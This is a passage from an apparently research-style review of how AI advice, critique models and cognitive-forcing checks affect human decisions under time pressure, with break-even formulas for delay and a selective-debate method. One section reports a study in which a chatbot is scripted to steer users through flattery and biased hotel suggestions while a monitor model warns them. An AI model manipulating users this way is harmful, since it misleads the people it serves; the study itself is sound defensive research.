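One plausible explanation is whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two further experiments. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the AI's prediction appeared at the start, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the advice appeared after people had made their own decision, and those with more time were more likely to adopt it. Both results fit anchoring, in which people in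 a hurry stay close to whichever answer came first.

If that is right, time pressure should increase reliance on advice shown first and reduce reliance on advice shown after people decide. The alien experiment supports only the first prediction. Among people who decided first, overreliance rose slightly under the timers, from 0.36 to 0.44, though the rise was small enough to be chance. Swaroop and colleagues also hurried both stages, allowing 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 for reconsidering it, which may have mattered because people have less reason to defend an answer they rushed.

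The order of events would also explain why time pressure increases automation bias in some cases and not in others. A designer can partly control this by deciding what the user sees first.

### Advice that arrives after the decision

Mastrianni and colleagues tested AI support on 34 doctors and one nurse practitioner who treat serious injuries. Each worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. For each case, a recording averaging 91 seconds gave the ambulance crew's account, the vital signs and the examination findings. The participants had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. A countdown ended 30 seconds after the recording.

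In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a screen summarised the findings as the voice reported them. In the rest, the same screen also showed a recommendation for each decision after the report ended. These recommendations were right 75% of the time.

Neither kind of support detectably changed how long participants took. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. The summary alone did not clearly improve those odds.

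This does not prove that advice adds no time to a decision. The recommendations were prepared in advance and appeared instantly, whereas a real model would need time to produce them. The countdown also left participants little room to take longer. Most importantly, in 134 of the 408 decisions for which a recommendation was due, participants had answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared.

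People who did see the recommendation had often made up their minds already. About half of all first answers came after the ambulance report and the vital signs but before the examination results. Participants corrected their answer in 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation contradicted it. Wrong recommendations led someone to switch to a wrong answer only twice. One emergency doctor wrote that a conflicting recommendation "forces me to stop and think", even if it is wrong. So late advice can prompt people to question a first impression. Answering early gave participants some protection against wrong recommendations, but it also left most of their own errors uncorrected.

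There is also some doubt about whether the recommendations caused the improvement. If they had, correct ones should have led to better decisions than wrong ones, but Mastrianni and colleagues found no detectable difference. Among final answers chosen while the voice was still speaking, when the two screens looked the same, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with the summary alone. Some of this gap probably arises because an early wrong answer that someone later corrected counts as a late answer, and the rest may be chance.

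The timing of these decisions is the more useful result for a critique model. If the model waits for all the information, some doctors will have acted before its critique arrives, and the longer the critique takes to generate, the more doctors this will affect. An earlier critique would be based on less information.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine, where it takes forms such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, the experiment that introduced it for AI advice, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

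Three designs forced people to think. In one, they had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they had to make their own decision before seeing it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The comparison groups saw the advice and explanation immediately.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these meals, compared with 27% under forcing. People with no AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

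Over all the meals, forcing made no difference. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time without it and 57% with it. If it helped that much when the AI was wrong, it probably hurt a little when the AI was right. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient in roughly 72% of meals without forcing and 67% with it. This is the drawback of slowing people down whether or not there is reason to doubt the advice.

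The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs. This suggests that a click, which takes about a second, might work as well as a 30-second wait, which would be useful for urgent decisions. But the participants had no time limit, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the designs are equally good.

Very short pauses may be enough for simple judgements. In *Pause before action* (2025), a 1-second pause before the options appeared made people more accurate. A 2.5-second pause also improved accuracy but irritated people more. The pause was meant to clear the mind before a choice, and a doctor who needs to rethink a treatment plan would probably need more than a second.

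#### Questions about the plan

Forcing can also direct people's attention to a particular weakness. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people used AI for writing tasks and reviewed the AI's plan before accepting its draft. One group had to answer questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, and a third did both.

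The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing the mental effort the task required. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better or even worse. Adding a second check to one that already works well may therefore not help, and it will take more time.

#### A warning with and without a forced reply

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested something close to a critique model. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points in the conversation. For example, it might flatter them before making a suggestion, or praise one hotel and barely mention another. For some participants, a second model monitored the conversation and, when it detected an attempt to steer them, displayed a warning with a question to reflect on.

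| Group | Share of steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning the participant could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning did significantly better than no warning. The warning that required a reply fell between the two and wasn't clearly different from either. The experiment therefore gives no reason to require a reply to a timely warning, but with 30 people in each group, it can't show that requiring one makes the warning worse.

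The number of interruptions may have mattered, because someone who has just typed a reply to a pointless warning may well give the next one less thought. Based on the published error rates, each participant in the forced-reply group had to write about 13 replies over 28 turns of conversation, almost a third of them at turns scripted to contain no manipulation.

Following a steered suggestion isn't always a mistake, since good advice can come after flattery. It was most clearly a mistake when people chose between two hotels and the chatbot favoured the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the people who saw no warnings chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw warnings they could dismiss.

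Two other groups read a briefing on manipulation before the conversation began. They followed about 60% of the suggestions, but the difference from no warning was not quite significant. Such a briefing is worth testing in a larger study because it would add no time to the decision itself and so would suit the most time-critical settings.

Forcing also failed in an experiment with 373 people cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Three forms of it did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

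#### What users say about a check

Asking users which check they find helpful is an unreliable way to choose one. In *To Trust or to Think*, people tended to give lower ratings to the designs that best helped them resist wrong advice. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study found the what-if questions more helpful, but the questions about assumptions worked better. The dismissible warnings in *AI Watchdog* changed people's choices without making them more likely to report that the chatbot had manipulated them. Across all groups in that study, 80% of participants never flagged a message as manipulative.

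An evaluation therefore has to include advice that the testers know to be wrong, and count how often people follow it.

### Showing what speaks against a plan

The closest thing to a counter-evidence section that any of these experiments tested was a list of treatments to avoid.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave difficult cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give over the next four hours and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each case offered 14 to 16 combinations, which five experienced specialists had rated in advance. A choice counted as optimal if no other option had a higher rating.

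The AI model estimated the risk of each treatment from what had happened to 100 similar patients. It did well on sepsis patients in general but often did badly on complicated ones like these. The last column of the table shows how often the physicians would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the model's advice.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice |
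|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made significantly better choices when the AI gave one recommendation than when it listed options to avoid, and no other difference between formats was significant. No format differed significantly from having no AI, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommendation helped or that the list did harm.

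Surprisingly, physicians made the best decisions with this poor recommendation. They often accepted part of it, for instance by keeping the suggested fluids and changing the vasopressors, and these adapted plans were frequently optimal. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single clear proposal that looked wrong made physicians reassess the patient, and the trauma doctors described something similar. A plain recommendation may have some of the effect of a critique on an expert, although a novice might simply follow it.

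The list of options to avoid, by contrast, mostly ruled out treatments that few physicians wanted to use. Without AI, they chose the listed treatments only about 10% of the time, so correct warnings could prevent few mistakes. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Unlike this list, a counter-evidence section would respond to a recommendation and point to evidence against it in the patient's own record, and these differences could matter. The physicians who saw the list received no recommendation, and the list labelled treatments as high-risk based on deaths among similar patients. A statement such as "this patient's lungs are already filling with fluid" would give the physician something to verify at the bedside. Two physicians also suggested showing the list only after they had made an initial decision. The warning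 would then at least concern a choice they were considering.

Sivaraman and colleagues set no time limit and reported only a median of 106 seconds per case across all formats, so we can't tell whether the longer lists took longer to use. Eight physicians commented that the AI added to their burden, and all eight had seen one of the two list formats.

Mastrianni and colleagues also came close to testing a counter-evidence section. Following the idea of evaluative AI, they designed a screen that listed findings for and against an intervention in separate columns, and showed it to nine emergency physicians in interviews. Several preferred designs that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time. The timed experiment used a version based on those preferences, so participants did not use the two-column screen under a countdown.

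### Which checks help under time pressure

Deciding first is the only check in these experiments that reduced overreliance while a timer was running. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, and the check added 14 seconds per decision without a proven gain in accuracy. There is no comparable result for experts under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues measured how pathologists used AI advice but gave them no safeguard, and Mastrianni and colleagues compared different kinds of support with no support.

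The dismissible warning looks like the best candidate for the next timed experiment. It changed people's decisions in *AI Watchdog*, users with good reason to ignore it don't have to do anything, and it appears only when the second model flags a problem. We don't know whether users in a hurry would read it.

The case for a counter-evidence section in urgent decisions is even weaker. The list of treatments to avoid, which was tested on experts with no time limit, gives mild reason to doubt one version of it. A fair test would show users a recommendation with specific evidence against it, include cases where the recommendation is wrong, and record the time for each format separately.

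## Deciding whether a check is worth its delay

In the timed alien experiment, deciding before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per case and may have raised the average score by 0.02. The delay is worthwhile if the gain outweighs the harm done by waiting. Comparing the two requires measuring lost time and wrong decisions in the same unit.

### Finding the time budget

The time budget is the total time a decision allows for advice, checks and thought. Its size depends on how the harm from delay builds up. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) distinguishes three common patterns. Under urgency, every moment of delay does some harm, as when a patient is losing blood. Under a deadline, delay does almost no harm up to a certain point and a great deal after it. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) mentions a chemical reaction that a laboratory has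 to stop after 35 seconds. The third pattern is a deadline whose timing is unknown.

A designer needs to know whether the harm from delay rises steadily or comes all at once at a deadline. If it rises steadily, the designer has to work out how many seconds of delay the check is worth. If there is a deadline, the check only has to finish in time. When the deadline is uncertain, the expected harm often rises steadily. For example, if a target is equally likely to drive away at any moment in the next 1,000 seconds, each second of delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing it.

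Some deadlines are only assumed. The countdown in the alien experiment made people hurry, although nothing happened when it ran out. A response-time target or a software timeout can put the same pressure on a doctor or an officer. One way to test a deadline is to ask what would happen if the decision came 30 seconds later. The deadline is real if the patient would get worse, but if the department would only miss a performance target, the hospital can change the target.

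Even when a deadline is real, only part of the time before it is available for the check. Suppose a commander has 60 seconds, and needs 25 to read and consider the plan and 10 to give the order. If none of the steps overlap, 25 seconds remain to run the check, read its result and reconsider.

People can sometimes extend the time available. Horvitz and Seiver discuss whether a paramedic should treat an injured patient on the spot or drive to the hospital at once. Treating the patient there delays surgery, but it may slow the patient's decline. If giving fluids takes three minutes and makes up for five minutes of bleeding, the patient is two minutes better off.

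The time available for a check also changes during a single emergency. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*, which describes how the work moves from dispatch to the journey, the scene and the hospital handover. During the journey, the crew receives updates but can't treat the patient yet, so a check on the treatment plan doesn't delay treatment if it finishes before they arrive. At the scene, the crew has to examine the patient, run the equipment and talk to colleagues, and reading takes time away from those tasks.

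### Putting a price on a second

Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, developed a method for measuring the harm of delay in emergency medicine. They use "time-dependent utility" to mean the value of an outcome that depends on how late treatment starts. An interviewer asks someone to imagine having an acute illness that doctors will treat at a given time. The person can instead take an imaginary cure that either removes the illness instantly or kills painlessly. The interviewer looks for the risk of death at which the person has no preference between the two, then repeats the question for a later treatment time. People will accept a riskier cure if the ordinary treatment comes later, and the increase in the risk they accept measures the harm of the delay.

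Suppose someone would accept a 2.0% risk of death to avoid treatment that starts now, and a 2.6% risk to avoid treatment that starts in a minute. The one-minute delay is then as bad as an additional 0.6-percentage-point risk of death. Horvitz and Rutledge measure such risks in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the delay is equivalent to 6,000 micromorts, or 100 per second. If choosing the wrong treatment is as bad as a 10% risk of death, or 100,000 micromorts, then each second of delay is one-thousandth as bad as a wrong decision.

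Doctors often don't know which condition they are dealing with, and delay may be harmless in one and deadly in another. Horvitz and Seiver therefore average over the possibilities:

expected cost of delay = max_A Σ p(H) × u(A, H, now) − max_A Σ p(H) × u(A, H, later)

Here H is a possible condition, p(H) its probability, A an action and u the value of taking that action at that time. In one of their examples, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely has a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference. But there is a 10% chance that he has bleeding inside the skull, which needs immediate care. If each minute of delay lowered his chance of survival by two percentage points with that bleeding, and made no difference without it, the average loss would be 0.2 points a minute.

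The harm from each second of delay can change over time. The survival curves that Horvitz and Seiver obtained from trauma experts aren't straight lines, so the harm from further delay depends partly on how long ago the injury happened. For a check that takes a few seconds, assuming a constant rate of harm is usually accurate enough.

### The value of further computation

Knowing how much is lost with each second of delay also helps to decide how long a computer should spend on a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory for this in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Their central idea is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing. Under the resulting rule, given in Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), the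 computer keeps taking the computing step with the highest expected value until no step has a positive expected value. Russell tested the rule on the board game Othello, where his program won six games out of eight against a standard program that looked six moves ahead, while examining about one-sixtieth as many positions.

Horvitz and Rutledge applied the same principle to medicine in a program called Protos, which estimated the probability of a disease more and more precisely and stopped when further precision was no longer worth the wait. In one case, it had to distinguish heart failure, which is treated by removing fluid from the body, from low blood volume, which is treated by adding it. At first, the value of treating heart failure fell by about 0.1% per second, and Protos refined its estimate for 115 seconds. When the patient's blood pressure dropped, that rate rose to 0.8% per second,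 and Protos stopped after 30 seconds. It recommended treating heart failure both times.

A designer can choose the effort setting of a critique model in the same way. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gives suitable figures from a simple task, in which commercial models had to tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. It reports that Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 96.6% with its thinking mode on, while its median time rose from 8 to 85 seconds. That is a gain of about 0.4 percentage points per extra second, which would be worthwhile at the slower of the two rates in the heart failure case, but not at the faster one. With thinking on, GPT took 104 seconds instead of 70 and its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3%, so the extra thinking would not be worthwhile even if delay did no harm.

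Removing reasoning to save time can also make a model perform worse. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) scores models on whether their current decision is right as the information changes. Without reasoning, the model Terra answered 0.77 seconds faster and scored higher. Luna answered 1.13 seconds faster, but its accuracy fell so much that it scored lower overall.

### The break-even rule

For a check that either runs or doesn't, the calculation is simpler. It needs five quantities:

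- p, the chance that the advice is wrong
- d, the share of errors that the check corrects
- f, the share of right decisions that the check spoils
- L, the loss from a wrong decision
- c, the cost of one second's delay

Assume that the user would follow the advice if there were no check. The advice is wrong with probability p and the check corrects a share d of those errors, so it saves p·d·L on average. The advice is right with probability 1 − p, and spoiling a share f of those decisions costs (1 − p)·f·L. A delay of t seconds costs c·t. The check is worthwhile if what it saves exceeds what it costs:

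p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c·t

Dividing by c gives the longest worthwhile delay:

t* = [p·d − (1 − p)·f]·L/c

A hypothetical critique model checks treatment plans, 10% of which are wrong. It corrects 40% of the wrong plans and makes 2% of the right ones wrong, and each second of delay adds a loss of 0.001L. These figures are invented.

t* = [0.10 × 0.40 − 0.90 × 0.02] / 0.001 = (0.040 − 0.018) / 0.001 = 22 seconds

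The false objections cancel almost half of the benefit, even though the critique spoils only one right decision in 50. Right decisions are nine times as common as wrong ones here, so even a small f offsets much of the benefit.

The 22 seconds have to cover the whole delay, including the time to read the critique and think about it. If that takes 10 seconds, the models have 12 left. That would be enough for the short critique from GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, which takes about 8 seconds, but not for the 23-second audit.

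Suppose that 80% of users skip the critique but still wait for the models. Only 20% can benefit, so the average benefit is worth 0.2 × 22, or 4.4 seconds. Reading takes an average of 0.2 × 10, or 2 seconds. That leaves 2.4 seconds for the models, less than the fastest critique estimated earlier would take. A check that most people ignore can therefore do more harm than good overall, even if it helps the people who read it.

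#### Estimating d and f

Both d and f refer to the user's final decisions, so counting the faults that a critique model flags isn't enough. If the user would have caught some of the errors anyway, d should include only the additional ones. The meal experiment in *To Trust or to Think* gives a rough example. Forcing people to think made them right in 19 percentage points more of the meals where the AI was wrong, which was a quarter of the total, and in about 5 points fewer of the rest:

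0.25 × 0.19 − 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.01

At the same loss of 0.001L per second, that gain would justify a 10-second delay but not the design that made people wait 30 seconds.

On average, a check that took no time would never make an ideal user's decisions worse. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves this for computations in general: a decision-maker who updates correctly on the result can always keep the original choice, so the computation's expected value can't be negative before accounting for delay. But real users may believe a fluent but mistaken objection. When (1 − p)·f is greater than p·d, the check makes decisions worse on average, no matter how fast the hardware is.

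#### The limits of one calculation

A perfect check would correct every error and introduce none. In the hypothetical case, it would be worth a delay of up to 0.10/0.001, or 100 seconds. This agrees with a theorem in Hay, Russell and colleagues' *Selecting Computations* (2012), which shows that the best possible policy takes, on average, no more computing steps than the value of perfect information divided by the value lost by taking each step. With these figures, a designer doesn't need to estimate d or f to reject a check that takes two minutes for every plan. The limit applies to the average, so an occasional longer check may still be sensible.

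Judging each check separately can also be misleading. Hay and colleagues show that a program that looks only one step ahead tends to stop computing too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. Similarly, a doctor might dismiss one objection but reconsider after two. Two checks could then pass the break-even test together even if each fails it alone, so it's worth testing the combination too.

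### When other cases are waiting

So far, c has covered only the harm to the current case, but in a queue, time spent on one patient also delays the others. Swaroop and colleagues' study illustrates how much this can matter. Participants had 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) to treat as many aliens as they could.

| | Advice shown first | Participant decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per alien | 41 s | 55 s |
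| Average score per alien | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Aliens treated in 20 minutes | 29 | 22 |
| Total points | 21.7 | 16.6 |

The check improves each decision slightly but lowers the total score for the shift by about five points. The average score with the check would have to be 0.99 to make up for the seven aliens left untreated.

The break-even rule gives the same answer once c includes the lost work. A participant without the check earns 0.74 points in 41 seconds, or 0.018 points per second, so a gain of 0.02 points justifies a delay of 1.1 seconds, but the check took 14 seconds. It would probably not be worth the delay even for heavy overreliers on hard questions, whose gain of 15 percentage points would justify about 8 seconds. In the group that switched between formats, deciding first took an average of 23 seconds longer under time pressure.

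These totals treat a wrong medicine and no medicine as equally bad, because both score zero. In a hospital, the wrong medicine can be worse. Over the shift, participants would miss 7.6 points on the aliens they treated without the check and 5.2 with it. If every missed point also did more than about 2.1 points' worth of harm, the total would be higher with the check, despite the queue. But patients left waiting may also get worse, which would count against the check.

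*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a more general queue, in which several tasks wait for one person's answer. Each task has its own cost of delay, and the model counts interrupting the person and the time spent answering as separate costs. If the whole queue waits while the person deals with a check, the costs of delay add up. In the hypothetical case, adding three equally urgent patients cuts the longest worthwhile delay from 22 seconds to 5.5. This lower limit applies only to time that occupies the doctor. If she can treat someone else while the models run, the running time delays only the first patient.

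When a single grave decision is at stake and no other cases are waiting, the delay causes no lost cases. A gain of 0.02 would then justify 14 seconds if each second of delay did less than about 0.14% of the harm of a wrong decision. Because the 0.02 is uncertain, this would be a weak reason to adopt the check, but the queue would no longer be a reason to reject it.

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a Welsh unit that sends specialist teams to the most serious emergencies. Two people, working 12-hour shifts, watch a list of all the calls to the ambulance service. Nearly 2,000 calls arrive each day, or one every 43 seconds on average, and the unit sends a team to about 15 incidents a day. A 14-second check on every call would occupy one person for almost eight hours a day. Checking only the 15 decisions to send a team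 would take three and a half minutes.

But the arrangement that adds less delay would catch only unnecessary dispatches. It would miss any patient whose call the staff had passed over, which may be the more serious error. Wilson and colleagues consider the first of the unit's three decision steps the most promising place for AI support, provided it is unobtrusive. Presumably this step also handles the most calls, so even short interruptions there would add up to a long delay.

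### When a mistake can't be undone

Irreversible harm raises L, and the longest worthwhile delay rises in proportion. If a wrong decision is ten times as bad and each second of delay does as much harm as before, the limit rises from 22 seconds to 220. When someone can easily reverse a decision, L is only the harm done before they reverse it. A doctor who can stop an infusion after a minute has less reason to wait for a critique before starting it.

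In a cardiac arrest, the harm from delay may be as irreversible as the harm from a wrong treatment, so both L and c are high and the answer may hardly change. A strike is different if the unit could find the target again tomorrow, because it could still act after a delay but couldn't bring back civilians killed by mistake.

That strike also shows why one value of L may be too simple. If the critique correctly stops a strike, it saves lives. If it wrongly stops one, the unit loses an opportunity. Using L₁ for the loss from following wrong advice and L₂ for the loss from abandoning right advice, the rule becomes:

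t* = [p·d·L₁ − (1 − p)·f·L₂]/c

With the earlier figures and c at 0.001L₁, the longest worthwhile delay rises from 22 to 38 seconds if a needless cancellation is only a tenth as bad as a wrong strike. It falls to 4 seconds if a needless cancellation is twice as bad as a wrong strike, for example because the target is about to launch an attack.

The size of these losses also depends on whose interests count. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) uses invented figures for a clinic that is considering AI for reading cancer scans. If the clinic counts only the diagnoses, the AI raises the value of its decisions from 0.18 to 0.40. Once it also counts the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow when an error is traceable to the AI, the value drops to 0.15. Reviewers discover 80% of the cancers that a doctor missed because of the AI, but only 1% of those the doctor found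 because of it.

A check could create the same conflict. If a doctor abandons the right treatment because of a check's objection, the objection leaves a record, whereas few people investigate a treatment that went well. A hospital might therefore reject a check that is good for its patients. Anyone who uses the break-even rule should state whose losses L₁ and L₂ represent.

### When the error rate is uncertain

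The result is very sensitive to p. With d, f and c as in the hypothetical case, each percentage point adds 4.2 seconds.

| Chance that the advice is wrong | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 5% | 1 s |
| 10% | 22 s |
| 20% | 64 s |
| 30% | 106 s |

The check spoils more decisions than it corrects when the first model's error rate is below about 4.8%. This threshold is f/(d + f), where d is the share of wrong decisions the check corrects and f is the share of right decisions it spoils. Improving the first model can therefore make an existing check harmful, so a hospital that upgrades the model should test the check again.

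If p is uncertain, its average is enough to decide whether to run the check on every case, as long as d and f don't change with p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The longest worthwhile delay is 1 second at 5% and 43 seconds at 15%, which averages to 22 seconds, the same as for a known p of 10%. Finding out which rate is correct would still be much better, because a 20-second check is clearly worthwhile at 15% but not at 5%.

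The average has to come from cases like the one being decided. For the sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested, using the general error rate would understate the value of a check for complicated patients, who need one most.

### When there is a hard deadline

Under a hard deadline, a second costs nothing until time runs out, so c is no longer useful. What matters is the chance q that the check makes the user miss the deadline. In the hypothetical case, the check improves the decision by 0.022L on average. If missing the deadline is as bad as a wrong decision, the check is worthwhile only if:

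(1 − q) × 0.022L > q × L

This requires q to be below about 2.2%. A critique model that is too slow on 5% of requests would fail the test, even if it is usually fast. But if the user acts on the unchecked advice when time runs short, the only loss from a late critique is the benefit it would have brought. The cut-off for waiting has to leave enough time to carry out the decision.

Multiplying the average benefit of such a check by the share of critiques that arrive in time can give a badly wrong estimate of its value. In an experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and a sample was automatically rejected if the answer came late. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the thinking mode's on-time answers improved on automatic rejection by about 0.05 on average, while its late answers would have improved on it by about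 0.25. The model took longest on cases where its answer made the most difference, so the multiplication predicted about twice the benefit that the thinking mode delivered.

If critiques follow the same pattern, the hypothetical check looks much worse. Suppose half of them arrive in time, and the late ones would have corrected five times as many errors. An average d of 0.40 then means about 0.13 for the critiques that arrive in time and 0.67 for the late ones. At d = 0.13, the benefit is 0.013L and the harm from false objections is still 0.018L, so the critiques that arrive in time make decisions slightly worse. Nobody has shown that critique models behave like this, but testers can easily find out by recording the critique's arrival time and the final decision for each case.

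Tests also need to include busy periods. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The processor produced three times as much text in total, but the share of answers written in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A hospital that runs its own models could face a similar jump in requests after a major accident, when doctors have the least time to wait.

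## Arranging checks so that they cost less time

The hypothetical critique model in the break-even example was worth a delay of up to 22 seconds. Only the time the user spends waiting counts toward that limit, so a check that runs for a minute can still be worthwhile if the user waits for only a few seconds of it. Designers can also skip a check where it is unlikely to help, or end it early.

### Running the check beside the main model

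A critique model can't start until at least part of a plan exists, but the other models in an audit can answer the same question while the main model is still writing. The three-model audit estimated earlier took 23 seconds at medium effort, including 8 seconds to compare the answers. If the other models finish by the time the plan is ready, the audit adds only those 8 seconds of delay.

The other models work without seeing the plan, so they may propose a different treatment but never examine the dose that makes the planned one dangerous. They also use computing capacity on every case, which can slow the main model when many people need it at once.

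A critique model can instead check the plan in pieces, for example examining the diagnosis while the main model works on the treatment. Then only the check on the last piece adds a delay. But an early objection may concern something that a later part of the plan explains, and the user loses time dismissing the objection.

### Showing the advice first

Letting the user read the plan while the critique runs saves time, but the user may settle on an answer before the critique arrives. In the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians usually did not change an answer they had already given, even when the advice was correct, and a late critique has to overcome the same reluctance.

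One remedy is to delay the action instead of the advice. The screen can show the plan at once but disable the drug-order button until the critique arrives or a time limit passes. This protects against acting too early, but not against anchoring on the plan.

The plan may also change before the critique arrives, so that the objection concerns a version nobody intends to use. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a related problem among language models. Suppose their estimate is 10 too high, and each correction removes half of the error it is based on. If the corrections use the current estimate, the error shrinks from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If they use the estimate from five rounds earlier, the first few corrections all subtract 5, and the error goes from 10 to 5, 0, −5 and −10. The rule is:

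e(t + 1) = e(t) − α × e(t − ℓ)

Here e is the error, t the round, α the strength of the correction and ℓ the lag in rounds.

Itkin wrote a program that calculated such corrections for eight numerical questions and passed them to groups of models with instructions to follow them. In an exploratory analysis, five of the six models tested produced significantly larger swings when corrections were delayed by five rounds than when they were immediate. For one of them, Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error was almost five times as large.

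The program already had the right answers and imposed the correction rule, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary critiques cause such swings. A second study used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier. It could not establish whether delay made the answers more or less variable, largely because the models often declined to answer. Neither study involved human users, who may well remember that they have already fixed a problem. Still, designers can easily guard against outdated objections by labelling each critique with the version of the plan it refers to, and withdrawing it if the part it criticizes has changed.

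### Preparing counter-evidence before the emergency

A critique at maximum effort is too slow for most emergencies, but a hospital could use that setting in advance to draft counter-evidence for its most common emergency recommendations, and have a specialist correct the text. When the system later recommends a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, the screen can immediately list the conditions that make the drug dangerous, such as recent major surgery.

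Warnings written in advance can't take account of the individual patient, and may be no more useful than the list of treatments to avoid in the sepsis experiment. It may work better to write the questions in advance and let software fill in the answers from the patient's record, so that the doctor reads "major surgery: nine days ago" instead of a general caution. Looking up a known item is much faster than asking a model to reason about the whole case, but an empty field doesn't prove that the patient had no surgery.

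Preparation helps only with decisions that someone foresaw. A military staff can collect objections to a planned strike weeks ahead, but if the target moves and the analyst asks for new options, the old objections may no longer apply. Someone also has to update the prepared text when guidelines or the main model change.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

The longest worthwhile delay for the hypothetical critique model rose from 22 to 106 seconds when the chance of wrong advice rose from 10% to 30%. A slow check can therefore be worth the delay if a quick screen first limits it to the riskier cases.

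Suppose that, in the break-even example, a one-second screen flags a quarter of the treatment plans, and these include 70% of the wrong ones. A flagged plan then has a 28% chance of being wrong, which justifies a delay of up to 98 seconds. An unflagged plan has a 4% chance, so low that the critique would spoil more decisions than it corrected. If the critique takes 20 seconds and runs only on flagged plans, screening cuts the average delay from 20 seconds to 6. The average net benefit rises from the equivalent of 2 seconds to about 18.

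The model's own confidence is an obvious basis for a screen, but Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, found that wrong answers often came with high confidence scores. Their method, also called iMAD, looks for hesitation in the model's text as well. It decides in four steps whether a debate is worth starting:

1. A single model answers the question and explains its reasoning. It then has to argue against its own answer, before giving a final choice and a confidence score for each side.
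2. A program measures 41 features of the question and the response, including their readability, the confidence scores and the number of hedging words such as "maybe".
3. A small neural network turns these features into a score between 0 and 1. A low score suggests that the answer is wrong in a way that a debate could fix.
4. If the score is below 0.7, a debate starts, in which one copy of the model defends the answer, another challenges it and a third judges, for up to five rounds. Otherwise, the first answer stands.

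Fan and colleagues trained the network on two sets of questions that they left out of the tests. They first tried to train it to predict which answers a debate would fix, but this worked badly because debates fixed only 6% to 9% of the training answers, and a debate might fix an answer on one run and fail on the next. They therefore trained it to tell right answers from wrong ones, and penalized it most for giving a wrong answer a high score.

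The main tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model from Google.

| Questions | One model | Debate on every question | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6%, 653 tokens | 81.9%, 4,034 tokens | 82.0%, 1,300 tokens |
| General and professional knowledge | 86.8%, 764 tokens | 89.5%, 3,348 tokens | 89.2%, 1,010 tokens |
| School mathematics | 71.3%, 618 tokens | 76.4%, 3,446 tokens | 84.8%, 1,025 tokens |

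On three further sets of questions about images, iMAD was slightly more accurate than constant debate. Across all six sets, it used 57% to 70% fewer tokens.

On the medical questions, iMAD improved accuracy about as much as constant debate did, while starting a debate on only 13.5% of the questions. Constant debate corrected 11.9% of all answers but spoiled 6.6%, a net gain of 5.3 points. iMAD corrected fewer answers (7.1%) but also spoiled fewer (1.7%), a net gain of 5.4 points.

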